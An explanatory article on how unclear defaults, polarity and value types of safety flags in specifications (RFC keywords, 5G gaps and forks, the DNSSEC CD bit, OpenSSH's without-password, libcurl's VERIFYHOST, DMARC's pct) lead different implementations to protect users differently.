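# How unclear or inverted safety flags in specifications lead to different security behaviour

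## How can two programs follow the same specification and protect users differently?

A specification is a document that states how a protocol or programming interface must behave. A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow to exchange messages, and a programming interface is the set of commands that one piece of software offers to another. An implementation is a program written to follow a specification. Web browsers, mail servers and mobile-phone base stations are all implementations, usually of many specifications at once. Competing companies often write their implementations without seeing each other's code.

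Many specifications contain safety flags, which are fields or settings that turn a protection on or off or set how cautious the software should be. One flag might control whether a program checks the identity of the server it connects to, and another whether it asks before deleting a file. If the specification describes a flag badly, two programmers can read it carefully and write programs that both fit the wording but protect users differently. The difference can be hard to notice because the two programs may still exchange messages correctly, even if only one asks before deleting a file.

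The best-known specifications on the internet are RFCs ("Requests for Comments"), a numbered series of documents that began in 1969. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer-driven body, produces most of them, and its *About RFCs* puts the total at more than 9,000. Some RFCs are standards, while others record experiments or give information, as the RFC Editor's *What Is an RFC?* explains. The text of an RFC never changes after publication, so a changed rule appears in a new RFC and a reported mistake goes into a separate list of errata. The plain-text copy of an RFC doesn't show whether errata exist, so one programmer may know about a reported mistake while another working from the same document does not.

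Companies can choose whether to follow an RFC. *The Internet Standards Process* (Salz and Bradner, 2026), a draft revision of the IETF's own rules, describes an internet that runs on "voluntary adherence" to open protocols. It also allows a technical specification to leave parameters or options open. The highest grade, Internet Standard, requires several independent implementations that work together. The entry grade, Proposed Standard, usually requires no implementation, and the IETF notes that many standards never get past it. Even the requirement for Internet Standard mostly tests whether programs can communicate, and the two programs above would pass.

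Programmers also copy from existing code. Basin, Foster and colleagues (2025) point out in *It Takes a Village* that many protocols come with a reference implementation, a model program for others to test against. Its maintainers tend to update it more often than anyone updates the document, so it often becomes the de facto specification. A programmer who follows the document and one who follows the model program may then implement the same rule differently, each believing they have followed it correctly.

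### What MUST, SHOULD and MAY require

RFCs show how binding each rule is with requirement keywords, which are capitalized English words with fixed meanings. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), known as RFC 2119, set those meanings, and other standards bodies have since adopted them. MUST marks an absolute requirement, and MUST NOT marks an absolute prohibition. SHOULD lets an implementer depart from the rule for a valid reason, after understanding and weighing the consequences. MAY marks something optional.

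Two programs can follow the same specification and protect users differently if its wording makes a protection optional. For example, a specification might use MUST, SHOULD or MAY to fill the blank in "A program ___ ask the user before it deletes a folder." With MUST, a program that deletes without asking violates the specification. With SHOULD, the maker of an unattended backup server could leave the question out because nobody is there to answer it, and the program would still conform. With MAY, the maker needs no reason to leave it out.

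Under Bradner's rules for MAY, a program without an optional feature must still work with a program that has it, though perhaps with reduced functionality. If support for a safety flag is optional, a sender can therefore set the flag and get a normal-looking reply from a program that ignored it.

*Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (RFC 8174; Leiba, 2017) clarified that key words such as "must" have their special meanings only when written in capitals, and otherwise have their ordinary English meanings. But a rule can be binding without any key word. For example, "An absent flag counts as true" is a requirement if it appears in the part of the document that sets requirements, and a programmer who searches only for key words in capitals will miss it.

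The keyword SHOULD causes the most trouble. The Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), which approves IETF standards, issued a statement on the keywords because their use had become "less crisp" over the years. The IESG (2025) told authors not to write SHOULD merely to avoid committing to MUST, and to explain what happens to someone who ignores the advice. Bradner had already applied this argument to security in 1997, noting that the effects of ignoring a requirement can be "very subtle" and that most implementers did not take part in the discussions that produced it.

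### The four parts of a safety flag

A keyword fixes how strongly a rule binds. It does nothing for a flag whose meaning is itself unclear, and a flag's meaning has four parts:

- **Name:** the word that programmers and users see, and from which many of them will guess the rest.
- **Polarity:** whether "true" means that the protection is on or that it is off.
- **Default:** the value that software assumes when the flag is absent.
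- **Rule for unknown values:** what a program does with a value that the specification does not list, whether a typing mistake, the wrong type of data or an option from a later version. A program fails closed if it refuses such a value or keeps the protection on.

In an invented protocol for storing files, a message that tells a program to delete a folder can include a field with this description: "`confirm_delete` (true or false): whether the program asks the user before deleting." The description has two of the four parts. The name is reasonable, and the polarity is clear because true means that the program asks. It lacks a default and a rule for unknown values. Four messages are enough to show the problems this causes.

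| What the message contains | A reading that keeps the question | A reading that drops the question |
|---|---|---|
| No `confirm_delete` field | The programmer chose a cautious default, true | The programming language starts every yes-or-no variable at false |
| `null`, a marker for "no value" | The program treats it like an absent field and applies its cautious default | The program tests whether the value is true, and null is not |
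| `false` | The sender's software filled in false for a setting that nobody chose, so the program applies its own default | The sender switched the question off |
| `"false"`, a piece of text | Any text that is not empty counts as true | The program converts the word into the value false |

Reading plain `false` as "nobody chose" is the most strained of these interpretations, but the others come up in ordinary code, and real projects have had to decide how to handle most of them. The Kubernetes proposal *Built-in declarative defaults* observed that a null field and a missing field "probably have the same meaning". At the time, however, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, filled in the default for a missing field but not for a null one, which could trigger an error. In JSON Merge Patch, a standard format for describing changes to stored data, null means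 that the existing value should be deleted.

A plain `false` can also be lost in transmission. The Kubernetes API conventions describe a Go encoding option that omits any field with an empty value, and Go counts `false` as empty. A sender who deliberately chose `false` then transmits no field, and the receiver applies its default. The conventions advise against using the option where "not provided" and "provided but empty" should have different effects. They also distinguish required fields, where the writer must state a value, from optional ones, which may be missing unless the server supplies a default. Making `confirm_delete` a required field would rule out the first row of the table but not the other three.

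In HTML, the language of web pages, an attribute set to the text `"false"` can count as true. WHATWG's *Common microsyntaxes*, part of the HTML Standard, defines a boolean attribute as true when it is present and false when it is absent. The standard forbids "true" and "false" as values, but an attribute set to "false" is still present, so it counts as true. This surprises many people, but two browsers that follow the rule will treat the attribute the same way.

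### Gaps and forks

"Unclear" is an imprecise description of the problem with `confirm_delete`. In *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace it with something countable. They mainly study 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, whose specifications combine a formal description of each message with prose rules for handling it. The formal part allows an enormous number of valid messages, and the prose cannot cover every message in every situation.

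They treat each party to a protocol as a state machine. A state is a condition that a program can be in, such as "connected" or "waiting for an answer". A transition is a rule for leaving a state. When a program in state *s* receives message *m*, it moves to state *s′* and may send output *o*, written (*s*, *m*) → (*s′*, *o*).

Now fix one state *s* that the program can really reach and one message *m* that can arrive there. Collect every next state that the specification allows, and let Δ(*s*, *m*) stand for that set. The number of members, |Δ(*s*, *m*)|, gives the verdict:

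- |Δ(*s*, *m*)| = 1: the case is well specified.
- |Δ(*s*, *m*)| = 0: the case is a gap. It can arise, and the specification gives no rule for it.
- |Δ(*s*, *m*)| ≥ 2: the case is a fork. The specification allows two or more incompatible behaviours.

Their worked example involves the link between two parts of a 5G base station, a central unit and a distributed unit, which different companies may build. The units keep a separate connection for each phone. To end one, the distributed unit sends a release request that names the connection, and the central unit may then start the release. A clause on abnormal conditions adds only that if the request also lists candidate cells (cells made ready for the phone to move to) that belong to another connection, the central unit shall ignore those cells.

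Suppose the central unit is in a state *s* in which it holds no connection number 17. It then receives *m*, a well-formed release request for connection 17, perhaps late, after it has already dropped that connection. The procedure has only two rules. The main rule covers a phone's existing connection, and the abnormal-conditions rule covers stray cells. Neither applies, so Δ(*s*, *m*) is empty and the case is a gap.

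When the specification doesn't cover a request, a running program will still do something. One programmer might discard the request, another might send back an error, and a more cautious one might conclude that the two units are out of sync and reset far more than connection 17. Dang and colleagues define a conforming implementation as one that picks a single transition from those the specification allows. Read strictly, that definition leaves no transition to pick in a gap, so each programmer has to invent a rule. When the researchers tested two 5G programs on gaps of this kind, the programs followed different rules.

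By the same count, the ordinary case, in which connection 17 does exist, also looks like a fork. The central unit "may" start the release, so the text allows both a next state with the connection and one without it. This fork could well be deliberate, since a central unit might have good reason to keep a phone connected. Counting next states doesn't show whether a fork was intended, and Dang and colleagues leave that judgement to people. Basin and colleagues say that standards bodies often leave matters vague on purpose, because looser rules give companies more room to innovate. That is a fair defence of many forks, but a weaker one when the text leaves a protection open, because the users who end up without it had no part in the choice.

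The same count works for `confirm_delete`. Let *s* be "ready to delete" and *m* a delete request without the field. The possible next states are "waiting for the user's answer" and "folder deleted". If the specification gives no default, the case is a gap. If one page gives the default as true and another as false, or if the requirement to ask is only a SHOULD, the case is a fork. If the specification contains the sentence "A program MUST treat an absent field as true", only one next state remains. That rule doesn't cover null, because a request with null in it is a different message and needs its own count.

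Dang and colleagues exclude missing rules for states that no sequence of events can reach, and cases where every permitted reading leads to the same visible result. They prescribe repairing the specification itself, by adding the missing rule for a gap or, for a fork, by tightening the wording or giving the two programs an explicit way to agree on a choice. An unrepaired gap or fork in the rules for a safety flag can be a security risk, since an attacker may profit when two programs handle the same message differently.

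### Text, code or user

When a protection turns out to be off, the specification is only one suspect.

A specification can leave something out, allow more than one reading or be wrong. Basin and colleagues describe an error in the 1981 specification of TCP, the protocol that carries most internet traffic. A diagram showed a program answering a certain opening message with only an acknowledgement, but an example nine pages later showed it sending the acknowledgement together with an opening message of its own. Implementers followed the example, and a correction to the diagram appeared in 1989. A programmer who relied on the diagram would have followed the specification and still written a faulty program.

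A coding error occurs when a program departs from a clear specification. Suppose the storage protocol specifies how to treat absent fields, but a programmer forgets this and lets the variable start at false. The program then deletes without asking, as it might have if the protocol had not covered absent fields, and a user could not tell the two cases apart. But the specification is already clear, so rewording it would not help the people who run that program.

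In a user's misconfiguration, the specification is clear and the program follows it, but the user sets the wrong value. A harmless example is *Default attribute boolean value shouldn't be ignored*, a 2013 report to the makers of WebKit, the software at the core of Apple's Safari browser. It concerns a setting that selects a video's default text track, such as its subtitles. The reporter expected `default="false"` to mean false and complained that the browser treated it as true. A WebKit developer correctly replied that the browser was following the HTML specification. One can still criticize the rule's design for inviting the mistake, but a browser that changed the behaviour on its own would have differed from browsers that followed the specification.

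The causes can also occur together. Dang and colleagues describe a 5G feature that lets a controller subscribe to measurements of phones and use a list of conditions to restrict them, for instance to one customer's share of the network. The specification does not define how the conditions combine or what to do when one matches no phone. OpenAirInterface, an open-source 5G program, withholds the whole report if any condition matches nothing. Another, srsRAN, returns measurements for every phone it tracks, because its programmers had not finished the code that checks the list. They would need to finish that code for the filter to work, but without a rule in the specification they would still have to guess how the conditions combine.

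## Do flags that name the absence of a protection cause more mistakes?

Many safety flags are named for what they remove. Setting `skip_check` to true turns a check off and setting it to false leaves the check on, so a reader has to reverse the meaning to work out whether the protection applies. Experiments on negation give some reason to think such names cause mistakes. Two well-documented cases, one from the internet's naming system and one from a remote-login program, are weaker evidence than their reputations suggest.

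### What experiments on negation measured

Psychologists have timed people reading negative sentences since the mid-twentieth century. In *Response to Affirmative and Negative Binary Statements*, Peter Wason (1961) had people judge statements about whether numbers were odd or even. They took longer to judge the negative statements than the affirmative ones.

Herbert Clark and William Chase (1972), in *On the Process of Comparing Sentences against Pictures*, estimated how much longer people take to judge negative sentences. They showed people a sentence such as "The star isn't above the plus" with a picture of the two symbols, and timed how long they took to press a button for true or false. A simple affirmative judgement took about 1.8 seconds. They estimated that a negative added 685 milliseconds, a mismatch between sentence and picture added 187, and the word "below" instead of "above"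 added 93. They proposed that readers first compare the picture with the sentence minus its "not", then reverse the answer. Someone who reads `skip_check = false` plausibly does something similar, working out what skipping would mean and then reversing it.

Context can reduce that difficulty. In *The Contexts of Plausible Denial* (1965), Wason used eight circles, seven of one colour and one of another. People found it easier to deny that the odd one out had the common colour than to deny that one of the seven had the rare colour. A negative is easier when it marks an exception to what the reader expects, and turning off a safety check is usually an exception.

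Results for code are also mixed. In *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms*, Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson (2017) used an online game to record the time taken and errors made by about 220 professional programmers as they read short pieces of code that did similar things in different ways. Some negated conditions were harder to understand than their positive equivalents, but others were not. Code that took longer to read did not always cause more errors, so a construction that slows readers down does not necessarily mislead them.

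None of the participants in these experiments was configuring a program. The results make it likely that a negative flag name takes some extra effort to understand, but they don't show how often this leads to a wrong setting.

### The Checking Disabled bit

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. A laptop usually sends its queries to a resolver run by an employer or internet provider. The resolver gets the answer from authoritative servers, which hold the official records. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds digital signatures to those records. A validating resolver checks the signatures and, if they fail, withholds the records and reports a server failure.

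The Checking Disabled (CD) bit lets whoever is asking switch off the resolver's signature check for one query. Arends, Austein and colleagues (2005), in *Protocol Modifications for the DNS Security Extensions* (RFC 4035), give it a narrower meaning than its name suggests. With CD=0, the resolver checks the signatures. A program that sends CD=1 takes responsibility for checking them itself, and the resolver should then return even records that it would have rejected. This is useful when the resolver's clock is wrong, which makes valid signatures look expired, or when the sender trusts a key that the resolver doesn't know.

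RFC 4035 gives two instructions for the CD bit in a reply. Under its general rules for name servers, a server MUST copy the bit from the query into the response. Under its rules for authoritative servers, a server SHOULD clear the bit when composing an authoritative response. Both instructions produce 0 if the query has CD=0, but if it has CD=1, copying produces 1 and clearing produces 0, so implementations can differ.

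The conflict surfaced in June 2018, after Mark Andrews of the Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which makes the widely used BIND name server, added a test of this case to a tool that checks DNS servers. Several of the root servers, which sit at the top of the DNS, failed the test. Dukhovni (2018), in *Added a DO+CD test to genreport*, objected that the copying rule did not apply to authoritative replies. Andrews answered that RFC 4035 was "self inconsistent". Bellis, also at ISC, thought even "authoritative response" was unclear, because it could mean either a reply that contains nothing fetched from other servers or a reply carrying the bit that marks it as authoritative.

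Dukhovni's reading seems more natural, since the general rule itself refers readers to the later section for details. But a programmer who knows that MUST is stronger than SHOULD could reasonably copy the bit, and BIND does copy it. Reed asked why in *authoritative return CD?*, and mentioned having read that NSD, another name server, behaved differently. Hunt (2019), a BIND developer, could find no record of a decision. The code dated from 2004, and he suspected that it was "just an oversight" and that nobody had thought to treat authoritative replies separately from the others in which BIND copied the bit.

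Neither choice removes a check, because an authoritative server doesn't validate its own records when answering. The harm is mostly confusion. In *Allow response with AD bit in resolver*, a discussion among users of the nginx web server, one participant took CD=1 in a reply to mean that the records had failed DNSSEC. Under RFC 4035, the bit only repeats what the query's sender asked for. This is only one misreading, and an odd one, since "disabled" doesn't normally mean "failed".

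### One query under three models

A more important question is what a resolver should put in its queries to another resolver. Weiler and Blacka (2013), in *Clarifications and Implementation Notes for DNS Security (DNSSEC)* (RFC 6840), point out that one can read RFC 4035 as written for networks with at most one validating resolver between the user and the authoritative server. Real networks often have more. For example, an office resolver may forward its queries to the internet provider's resolver, and both may validate.

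Suppose a laptop sends the office resolver a query with CD=0 for the address of www.example.org. The resolver has no stored answer, so it forwards the query. Its next step depends on the model. In one model, it also depends on whether the resolver has a trust anchor for the name. A trust anchor is a public key that a resolver accepts as the starting point for checking signatures.

| Model | Office resolver has a trust anchor for the name | Office resolver has none |
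|---|---|---|
| Always set | It sends CD=1 and does the only required check | It sends CD=1, and neither resolver has to check |
| Never set when receiving CD=0 | It sends CD=0, and both resolvers check | It sends CD=0, and the provider's resolver checks |
| Sometimes set | It sends CD=1 and does the only required check | It sends CD=0, and the provider's resolver checks |

Suppose the record's signature is bad. Under "always set", the provider's resolver passes the record along anyway. If the office resolver has a trust anchor, it rejects the record. Otherwise, the record reaches the laptop. Under "never set when receiving CD=0", the provider's resolver stops the record and the laptop gets a failure, whether or not the office resolver could have checked the signature. Under "sometimes set", the office resolver stops the record if it has a trust anchor, and the provider's resolver stops it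 if not.

Weiler and Blacka nevertheless recommend "always set" and mark the other two NOT RECOMMENDED. They want one resolver to do all the validating, which makes results more predictable, and the office resolver to store every record in case a later query arrives with CD=1. They acknowledge that a resolver that sets the bit loses the benefit of stricter rules or additional trust anchors further upstream. The worst outcome in the table is also less common than it looks, because the root of the DNS has been signed since 2010. A resolver with the root's key therefore has a trust anchor for nearly every name, and for such a resolver "always set" and "sometimes set" have the same effect.

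The recommendation is a SHOULD, so a resolver can depart from it for good reason and still conform. Some programmers may never have seen it. Špaček (2017), in *RFC Errata*, reported that RFC 6840 had not added a reference to itself in the official registry of DNS header flags, so implementers would probably overlook the new rule. The IETF verified the report four years after RFC 6840 was published.

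### Why BIND rejected the recommendation

Andrews had fought the advice before it came out. Andrews (2012), in *WGLC*, a message sent during the working group's last call for comments, described two validating resolvers in a row with the same trust anchors. The domain has several authoritative servers, and one of them holds stale records whose signatures no longer validate. If the provider's resolver happens to ask that server, the following happens with CD=1:

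1. The provider's resolver passes on the stale records.
2. The office resolver checks them and finds that they fail.
3. The office resolver can't choose a different authoritative server, because only the provider's resolver talks to those.
4. The laptop gets an error, although another server had a good answer.

With CD=0, the provider's resolver detects the failure, tries another authoritative server and returns good records. Andrews therefore proposed sending CD=0 first, and repeating the query with CD=1 only after a server failure, in case the provider's resolver had a bad clock or an outdated trust anchor. In this example "always set" fails closed, because the user gets no address rather than a false one. Andrews was objecting to lookups that fail unnecessarily.

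In March 2012 Andrews wrote that he did not recommend publishing the document as it stood. The IETF published it the next year with its disputed recommendation unchanged. Andrews wrote in *Value of a DNSSEC validating resolver* (2023) that the group's chair had refused to reopen the issue. In *Cutting a zone with DNSSEC* (2015), he called RFC 6840 "just plain wrong" on this point and added that `named`, BIND's server program, did not follow it.

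BIND's own records complicate that claim. In 2004 Andrews changed the code so that BIND copied the CD bit into outgoing queries, except for names under a trust anchor, where it set the bit. That is close to "sometimes set". But ISC's *CD set incorrectly* (2017), an internal ticket, recorded that BIND always set CD=1 when it forwarded a query to another resolver, contrary to both the comment in the code and the developers' intention. So at least for forwarded queries, BIND did roughly what Andrews had said in 2015 it didn't do. The ticket cites two earlier ones about the same mismatch. A user in *DNSSEC and forwarding* had also noticed that `named` always set the bit when forwarding, which prevented him from leaving validation to the upstream resolver.

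ISC's *General DNS Reference Information* states that ISC aims for strict compliance with IETF standards and lists the exceptions. The BIND 9.20.27 manual still includes the "always set" advice among these exceptions because following it stops DNSSEC from working correctly through another resolver. ISC calls Andrews's order (CD=0, then CD=1 after a failure) the best algorithm, but this doesn't mean that BIND uses it. ISC's *Implement toggling CD flag when using a forwarder* requests this retry and the reverse, where a resolver starts with CD=1. ISC's note on a separate BIND fix describes `named` as forwarding queries without the CD bit, which had caused problems for names where an operator had deliberately suspended validation. The fix sets the bit only for those names.

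Unbound, another widely used resolver, initially did the opposite of BIND and later moved towards BIND's behaviour. In March 2016 it was setting CD on every query it forwarded. Morken (2016), in *message is bogus, non secure rrset with Unbound as local caching resolver*, reported that Unbound failed to resolve names through a BIND server until he patched Unbound to leave the bit unset. Two weeks later an Unbound developer, wouter (2016), changed Unbound so that it no longer sets the bit when forwarding without a trust anchor, and sets it only on repeated attempts when it has one.

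The users in that discussion disagreed about the bit even though they knew exactly what it did. One read CD=1 to mean that the sender would do its own validation and didn't need the forwarder's. Another replied that every resolver along the path has to suppress bad data, because otherwise a forwarder can store it and keep serving it. Renaming the bit "Checking Enabled" and reversing its values would not resolve that disagreement or the contradiction between MUST and SHOULD.

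The CD bit's name leaves out whose checking it disables. CD=1 is safe only if the sender checks the signatures, and some senders didn't. Unbound's `ignore-cd-flag` option is meant for networks with Windows Server 2008 machines that set the bit but could not validate DNSSEC themselves. Without the option, nobody checked the answers those machines received. Their programmers may have misread the flag or just wanted lookups to succeed. This is the closest thing to evidence against the CD bit's name, but a positive name that left out the same information would have had the same weakness.

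### "Without password" in OpenSSH

OpenSSH is a program for logging in to computers remotely. Its `PermitRootLogin` setting controls whether root, the administrator account with full privileges, can log in that way. One value, `without-password`, allowed root to log in only by methods other than a password, such as a cryptographic key. Someone new to the setting could easily think it allowed root to log in with no password at all, which is nearly the opposite.

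The developers knew that the name confused people. On 6 August 2015 Theo de Raadt (deraadt, 2015) added `prohibit-password` as a synonym because the old name was "causing too many questions". When version 7.0 came out five days later, OpenSSH (2015) called the new name a "less-ambiguous synonym". Another developer, jmc (2017), later changed the manual to describe `without-password` as a "deprecated alias", kept so that old configuration files would still work.

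The old name was also not fully accurate. Before version 7.0, `without-password` made the program refuse only the login method called "password". According to the release notes, it still allowed keyboard-interactive logins, in which the server sends prompts and the user types answers, and "password-less authentication" if an administrator had enabled those methods. Keyboard-interactive prompts often request a password, so root could still log in by typing one. In an unusual configuration, root could also log in without a password, as the alarming misreading of the name suggested.

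De Raadt's commit also fixed this, using a change he credited to another developer, Damien Miller. It replaced the rule "allow anything except the password method" with a short list of permitted methods: public keys, host-based login (which trusts the machine that the user connects from) and GSSAPI, an interface that organisations often use for single sign-on. Listing what to allow is more cautious, because any new method is blocked until someone adds it to the list, but the new code contained a mistake.

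OpenSSH is written in C, where the standard function for comparing two pieces of text returns zero if they are the same. C treats zero as false, so a programmer checking for a match has to write "equals zero" after the comparison. The new condition included "equals zero" for the first two methods but not for GSSAPI. The third test was therefore true for every method except GSSAPI, and because one true test was enough to permit the login, those methods were all allowed.

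| Login method for root | Before 7.0 | Intended in 7.0 | As written in 7.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public key | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Host-based | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| GSSAPI | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
| Password | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Keyboard-interactive | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

The table traces only this check. Other parts of the program also affected the outcome, and OpenSSH said that, depending on how the program was compiled, it could let root log in by password while blocking other methods. A user, simlu (2015), reported the GSSAPI half of the problem on 19 August in *Fix gssapi-with-mic support when is set to PermitRootLogin without-password*. Two days later Miller, signing as djm (2015), added the missing "equals zero" and credited a report by Mantas Mikulenas. Version 7.1 came out the same day, replacing the faulty version after ten days.

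The same commit introduced the new name and the error, but the error came from a tighter check that would have caused the same bug under the old name. The synonym needed only one line in a different file, which mapped `prohibit-password` to the same internal value as `without-password`. That line alone would have kept root's password blocked. Questions about the name contributed indirectly, because they prompted a change to the setting and the developers tightened the check at the same time.

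The effect on users depended on whether they had set the option themselves. Earlier versions defaulted to "yes", which allowed root to log in by password. A week before adding the synonym, deraadt changed the default to `without-password`, and version 7.0 shipped with that default under its new name. Administrators who had never changed the setting therefore did not get the new protection, while those who had deliberately chosen `without-password` could lose protection they already had.

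The "too many questions" show that people found `without-password` confusing, but not how many set it wrongly as a result. Someone who took it to mean "no password needed" would presumably have avoided it, and might have picked "no", which is stricter, or "yes", which is laxer. The confusion also had little to do with polarity, since the setting was never a choice between true and false. It was unclear whether "without" applied to the way root logged in or to the security of the account.

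The polarity mistake in the story involved the C function, whose result counts as true when two strings differ. An experienced programmer used it three times in the same condition and forgot to reverse the result once. The mistake fits the experiments on negation rather well, but a single mistake can't show that a function with the opposite polarity would have prevented it.

### The case for negative names

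The Go programming language's library for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, has a safety flag called `InsecureSkipVerify`. When a program connects to a server, the library normally checks that the server's certificate is genuine and matches the server's name. Setting `InsecureSkipVerify` to true turns those checks off, so the program will accept an impostor's certificate unless it does its own checks.

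The name of Go's `InsecureSkipVerify` setting contains two warnings, and `InsecureSkipVerify: false` is a double negative that takes a moment to work out. But Go sets every boolean to false until someone gives it a value, so a programmer who fills in other TLS settings and never thinks about this one still gets certificate checks. With a plain boolean called `VerifyCertificate`, the same programmer would get no checks, and the program would still appear to work. Forgetting a setting is probably more common than misreading one, so Go's designers had a good reason to make false the safe value.

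The CD bit benefits from the same arrangement. The 1987 DNS specification reserved several bits in each message for future use and required senders to set them to zero. DNSSEC later took two of them, including CD. A program written before DNSSEC therefore sends CD=0, and a validating resolver checks signatures on its behalf. If the designers had made the bit mean "please check", every old program would have gone without protection until somebody updated it.

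This argument is strongest where the designer can't choose what an unset flag means. In Python, a function can declare that `verify` is true unless the caller changes it, so the flag has both a positive name and a safe default. Go programmers can get a similar result with a setting that has a separate "not chosen" value, though this takes more code. Software can still lose a default when it stores or transmits the setting, whether the flag's name is positive or negative.

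The argument also depends more on which value turns the check off than on how the flag is worded. A Go programmer who forgets to set the flag is protected because false means "check the certificate", and that would still be true if the flag were called `AcceptAnyCertificate`, which has no negative in it. Likewise, the CD bit could have been called "Sender Will Check", with the same values and the same protection for old programs. The programmers of those Windows machines would also have seen from that name what they were promising.

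## What happens when a setting looks like yes or no but is not?

Even when a setting has a clear name and a safe default, programmers can misunderstand which values it takes. They use so many true-or-false settings that they easily assume a new one is the same. If it takes a number instead, some programming languages silently convert true to 1, which hides the mistake. The program then gets the protection the specification assigns to 1, which may be weaker than the default.

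### "True" in libcurl

libcurl, a library that programs use to fetch data from servers, has two settings for checking the certificate a server presents over TLS. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` controls whether libcurl checks that a trusted certificate authority signed the certificate. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls whether it checks that the certificate belongs to the server the program meant to reach. A program needs both checks, because anyone who owns a domain can get a properly signed certificate for it. Without the second check, a shop's payment software could accept a signed certificate for a stranger's website and send card numbers to that stranger.

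`VERIFYPEER` and `VERIFYHOST` look alike, but in 2012 the first was a yes-or-no setting and the second took 0, 1 or 2. According to the manual, 1 checked that the certificate contained a name, and 2 also checked that the name matched the server. In PHP, a language common on web servers, setting `VERIFYHOST` to `true` set it to 1, so a programmer who tried to turn the check on got less protection than one who left the setting at its default of 2.

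Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues found this mistake in payment software (*The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, 2012). They diverted programs to a simulated attack server that held several certificates. Two were self-signed, so the signature check should have rejected them. Another came from a real certificate authority but belonged to an unrelated domain, so only the name check could reject it. When a program connected anyway, they examined its code to find out why.

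Amazon's PHP library for merchants set both `VERIFYPEER` and `VERIFYHOST` to `true`. PayPal's library for its Payments Standard service did the same in an April 2012 release meant to fix an earlier version that had both checks off. The release restored the signature check but left the name check broken. Another PayPal library set both options by reversing the value of a flag called `trustAllConnection`, so "don't trust all connections" became `true` and then 1. The shopping-cart program ZenCart correctly set `VERIFYHOST` to 2 but turned `VERIFYPEER` off, so it checked the name in a certificate without checking that a trusted authority had signed it.

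Georgiev and colleagues called the interface "almost perversely bad" because two similar-looking settings took different kinds of value. They wrote that developers often made this mistake, but they gave no rate. The programmers at Amazon and PayPal were clearly trying to turn the check on, and one would expect someone at a payment company to notice the mistake.

### Seven libraries, several meanings of 1

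libcurl leaves encryption to a separate TLS library, and whoever builds libcurl chooses which one. A few days after the paper appeared, Oscar Koeroo (2012) posted a survey of seven of these libraries to the libcurl mailing list. He had read the code to see what each combination did with `VERIFYHOST`.

| TLS library | `VERIFYHOST` set to 1 | `VERIFYHOST` set to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | Full name check | Full name check |
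| GnuTLS | Logs a mismatch and connects | Full name check |
| OpenSSL | Full check for newer certificates; for older ones, logs a mismatch and connects | Full name check |
| QsoSSL | Left to the library, which Koeroo doubted could check names | The same |
| PolarSSL | libcurl ignored the setting and made certificate checks optional | The same |
| axTLS, CyaSSL | libcurl ignored the setting and checked no names | The same |

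The same PHP program, passing `true`, was therefore protected when libcurl used NSS but exposed when it used GnuTLS. With axTLS or CyaSSL, libcurl did not check the name even when the program passed the correct value.

For OpenSSL, "newer" certificates are those that list their names in the Subject Alternative Name field. Koeroo thought this had been normal since the early 2000s, with a long tail of exceptions. That narrows the fault, but the exceptions still matter because an attacker can choose which certificate to present.

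Daniel Stenberg, libcurl's lead developer, understood the value 1 in yet another way. In a reply to Koeroo, he described it as doing the check, logging the result and connecting regardless (Stenberg, 2012). According to the manual, the certificate must contain a name, but he acknowledged that most of the libraries didn't work that way, so even a PHP programmer who had read the manual carefully would not have known what 1 did.

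### Banning 1, then accepting it

On the day he noticed the paper, Stenberg opened a mailing-list thread under its title and complained that its authors had sent the project neither a bug report nor a patch. In a blog post, *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (2012), he added that the setting had worked this way for over ten years without objection. He also pointed out that the examples were all in PHP, and suggested that PHP could reject a boolean for this setting. He noted that libcurl itself has no boolean options and uses whole numbers instead, but this is a weak defence because it means a C programmer can't tell from the type which settings go no higher than 1.

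Yehezkel Horowitz (2012) argued on the list that the defaults were secure and that developers should read the manual. He was right about the defaults, but they didn't help the programmers who had set the option themselves.

Koeroo wanted to remove `VERIFYHOST` and let `VERIFYPEER` alone decide whether a connection was secure. Stenberg refused. Although he believed that almost everyone who turned off one check also turned off the other, turning off only one can be useful when a developer's test server has a valid signature but the wrong name. He also did not want to break programs that deliberately used 0, which he considered correctly written.

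Others wanted to make 1 mean the same as 2 and move the old behaviour of 1 to a new value. Mark Tully (2012) supported doing this with an arbitrary number, such as 27934, that nobody would pass by accident. Peter Sylvester (2012) suggested 3. Stenberg replied that hardly anyone used the old behaviour properly and that some TLS libraries didn't support it, so he preferred to drop it.

Stenberg's own proposal was to reject 1 with an error. Programmers would then have to write 2, which would also make their code safe if someone ran it with an older libcurl. Horowitz objected that people who don't read the manual might ignore the error too. Stenberg answered that the setting would then stay at its default, which was 2.

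Version 7.28.1 introduced the error on 20 November 2012, less than four weeks after the thread began. This failed closed for a program that had set nothing else. According to the current manual, in Debian's *CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST*, the error leaves the setting unchanged, so a program that had already chosen 0 would have stayed at 0.

Since version 7.66.0, libcurl has treated 1 and 2 alike, much as Tully and Sylvester had wanted. Programs that pass `true` now get the name check, even if they ignore errors. But a programmer who tests with a new version gets no warning that the same code is unsafe with 7.28.0 or earlier, a problem Stenberg had hoped to avoid.

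### A percentage that worked only at 0 and 100

The email standard DMARC had a setting that took a number but worked reliably only as a yes-or-no choice. DMARC lets the owner of a domain publish a policy for messages that carry the domain in their "From" line but fail authentication. The owner can express no preference (`none`), mark such messages as suspicious (`quarantine`), or ask receivers to refuse them (`reject`). Receivers can follow the policy or decide for themselves.

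An earlier version of DMARC had a `pct` tag, a whole number from 0 to 100, for introducing a stricter policy gradually. With `p=reject; pct=25`, the owner asked receivers to reject a quarter of the failing messages. Herr and Levine (2026) removed the tag in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (RFC 9989), the revision published in May 2026. They explain in an appendix that receivers usually applied `pct` inaccurately unless it was 0 or 100, with errors that "varied widely from one implementation to another". The default of 100 was easy to apply because it required no special processing.

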